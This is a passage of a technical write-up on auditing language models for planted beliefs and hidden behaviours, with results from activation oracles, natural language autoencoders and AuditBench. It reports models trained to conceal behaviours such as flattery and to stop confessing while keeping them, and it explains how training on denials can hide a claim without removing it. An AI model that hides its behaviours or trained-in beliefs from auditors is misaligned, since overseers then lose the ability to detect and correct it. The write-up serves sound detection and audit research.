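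In the experiment closest to a planted belief, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the favourite food, sport and other details of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open models, the oracle named the right detail about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly is better for a claim it states openly, since the fine-tuned open models gave the right detail more than 80 per cent of the time when asked.

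Oracles are more useful when a model's answers leave out what it has learned. In another test, models had been trained to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. An oracle can also read the difference between the activations before and after tuning. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this on models trained to give bad advice, the oracle typically identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, but little more.

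The oracle often gives wrong answers, and it doesn't indicate when an answer is uncertain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that the oracle may also reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower, an oracle could answer "Paris" from its own knowledge, whatever the tuned model believes. The auditor should therefore ask the oracle the same question using the control model's activations and look for differences in the answers.

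An oracle also needs a question, which is a drawback when nobody knows the claim. A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

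$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A good description has to contain much of the information in the activation. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true, so the researchers start both copies on ordinary summaries and penalise the describing model for drifting too far from them.

In the audit of the model with the hidden objective, agents with this tool could find the objective without any training data. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions that linked the addition to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, and the result depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea connecting them.

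The descriptions often include false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them against the text given to the model, general themes were more accurate than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. This is a drawback when looking for a planted fact, because the name is what matters. Mentions of "Italian landmarks" at several tokens would be a useful lead, but a single mention of Rome would be weak evidence. The method also takes a lot of computation. Training it for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and applying it to more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

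### How often audits succeed

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared many of these tools on the same task. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Some copies were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then taught the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or KTO. The KTO training treated confessions as bad answers and rewritten versions without the confession as good ones. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

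An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
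| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text without the chat format. Prefilling fixes the first words of its reply. Having the model write the user's turn can reveal the kind of user that appeared in its training data. Each tool helped only when another model generated many varied prompts for it. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

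How a model was trained affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool. On models trained on documents, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs. The hardest models to audit were trained on conversations and then with KTO. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, but on average they did slightly worse than chat on the KTO-trained models.

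These rates don't carry over directly to planted facts, because Sheshadri and colleagues used KTO to hide behaviours, and ordinary ratings wouldn't normally teach a model to hide a false claim. Anyone who asks a model with a planted belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome will get that answer, but an auditor who doesn't know the claim may never ask. The success rule was also generous, because a real auditor with ten guesses would still have to test all ten.

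The methods need very different access.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Questions from the claim graph | Replies from the tuned model and the control |
| GradSim | Weights and gradients of the model before tuning |
| CLaRE | Activations of the model before tuning |
| Search of the ratings | Prompts, answers and ratings, preferably with account labels |
| Comparison of replies | Replies from the model before and after tuning |
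| Prefilling and text completion | Control over the raw text the model reads |
| Activation oracle | Activations of the tuned model, and a trained oracle |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and weights, and enough computing power to train two copies |

An outsider who can only use a public chatbot can ask it questions but has no control model to compare its answers with, so even the simplest map requires the developer's help.

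### Checking a repair

After the developer tries to remove the claim, the auditor has to repeat the whole mapping with new questions. If the rate on reworded questions falls from 80 to 3 per cent but the rate on consequences falls only from 32 to 21, the repair has mostly taught the model not to say "Rome" when asked about the tower. The KTO training that Sheshadri and colleagues used in AuditBench similarly made models confess to their behaviours far less often, but the models kept those behaviours. Giving a thumbs down to every direct statement of a false claim is similar training, so it could hide the claim without removing it.

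Training a model on denials is even riskier. Slocum and colleagues found that models still learned most of the claims in documents labelled as false. Qin and colleagues' results on negation suggest why this negation neglect might happen. If "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome" have similar gradients, a training step that makes the denial more likely will also make the claim more likely.

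Suppose the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of 0.95. By the one-step formula, approving the denial alone raises the log-probability of the false claim by 95 per cent as much as it raises the denial's. Using DPO to prefer the denial to the claim does lower the claim's log-probability, but most of the effect cancels. For the same step factor, the drop is only 5 per cent as large as the denial's rise when it is approved alone. Preferring "Paris" to "Rome" should work better if the gradients of those answers are less alike. With a cosine of 0.5, the push against the claim would be ten times as strong.

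This is a prediction, because Qin and colleagues measured gradients in edited models and did not train on denials. A developer can test it with little effort by repairing one copy of the model with denials and another with the correct fact, then mapping the spread in both. If the developer still has the earlier model and can find all the planted ratings, removing those ratings and repeating the preference tuning from that model avoids the problem.

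The repair may also have to cover facts that the planting damaged. Wang and colleagues retrained GPT2-XL on the facts that an edit had disturbed most. Retraining on the top five reduced the damage substantially, but retraining on the top ten gave a slightly worse overall result. In one example, a damaged fact outside the top five stayed wrong. The auditor should therefore keep some questions out of the repair data, since a model can answer correctly on the facts it was retrained on and still get their neighbours wrong.

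A map that shows no sign of the planted fact applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Later training can bring out a fact that seemed absent, so after each update the auditor should repeat at least the direct questions and the questions about the fact's consequences.
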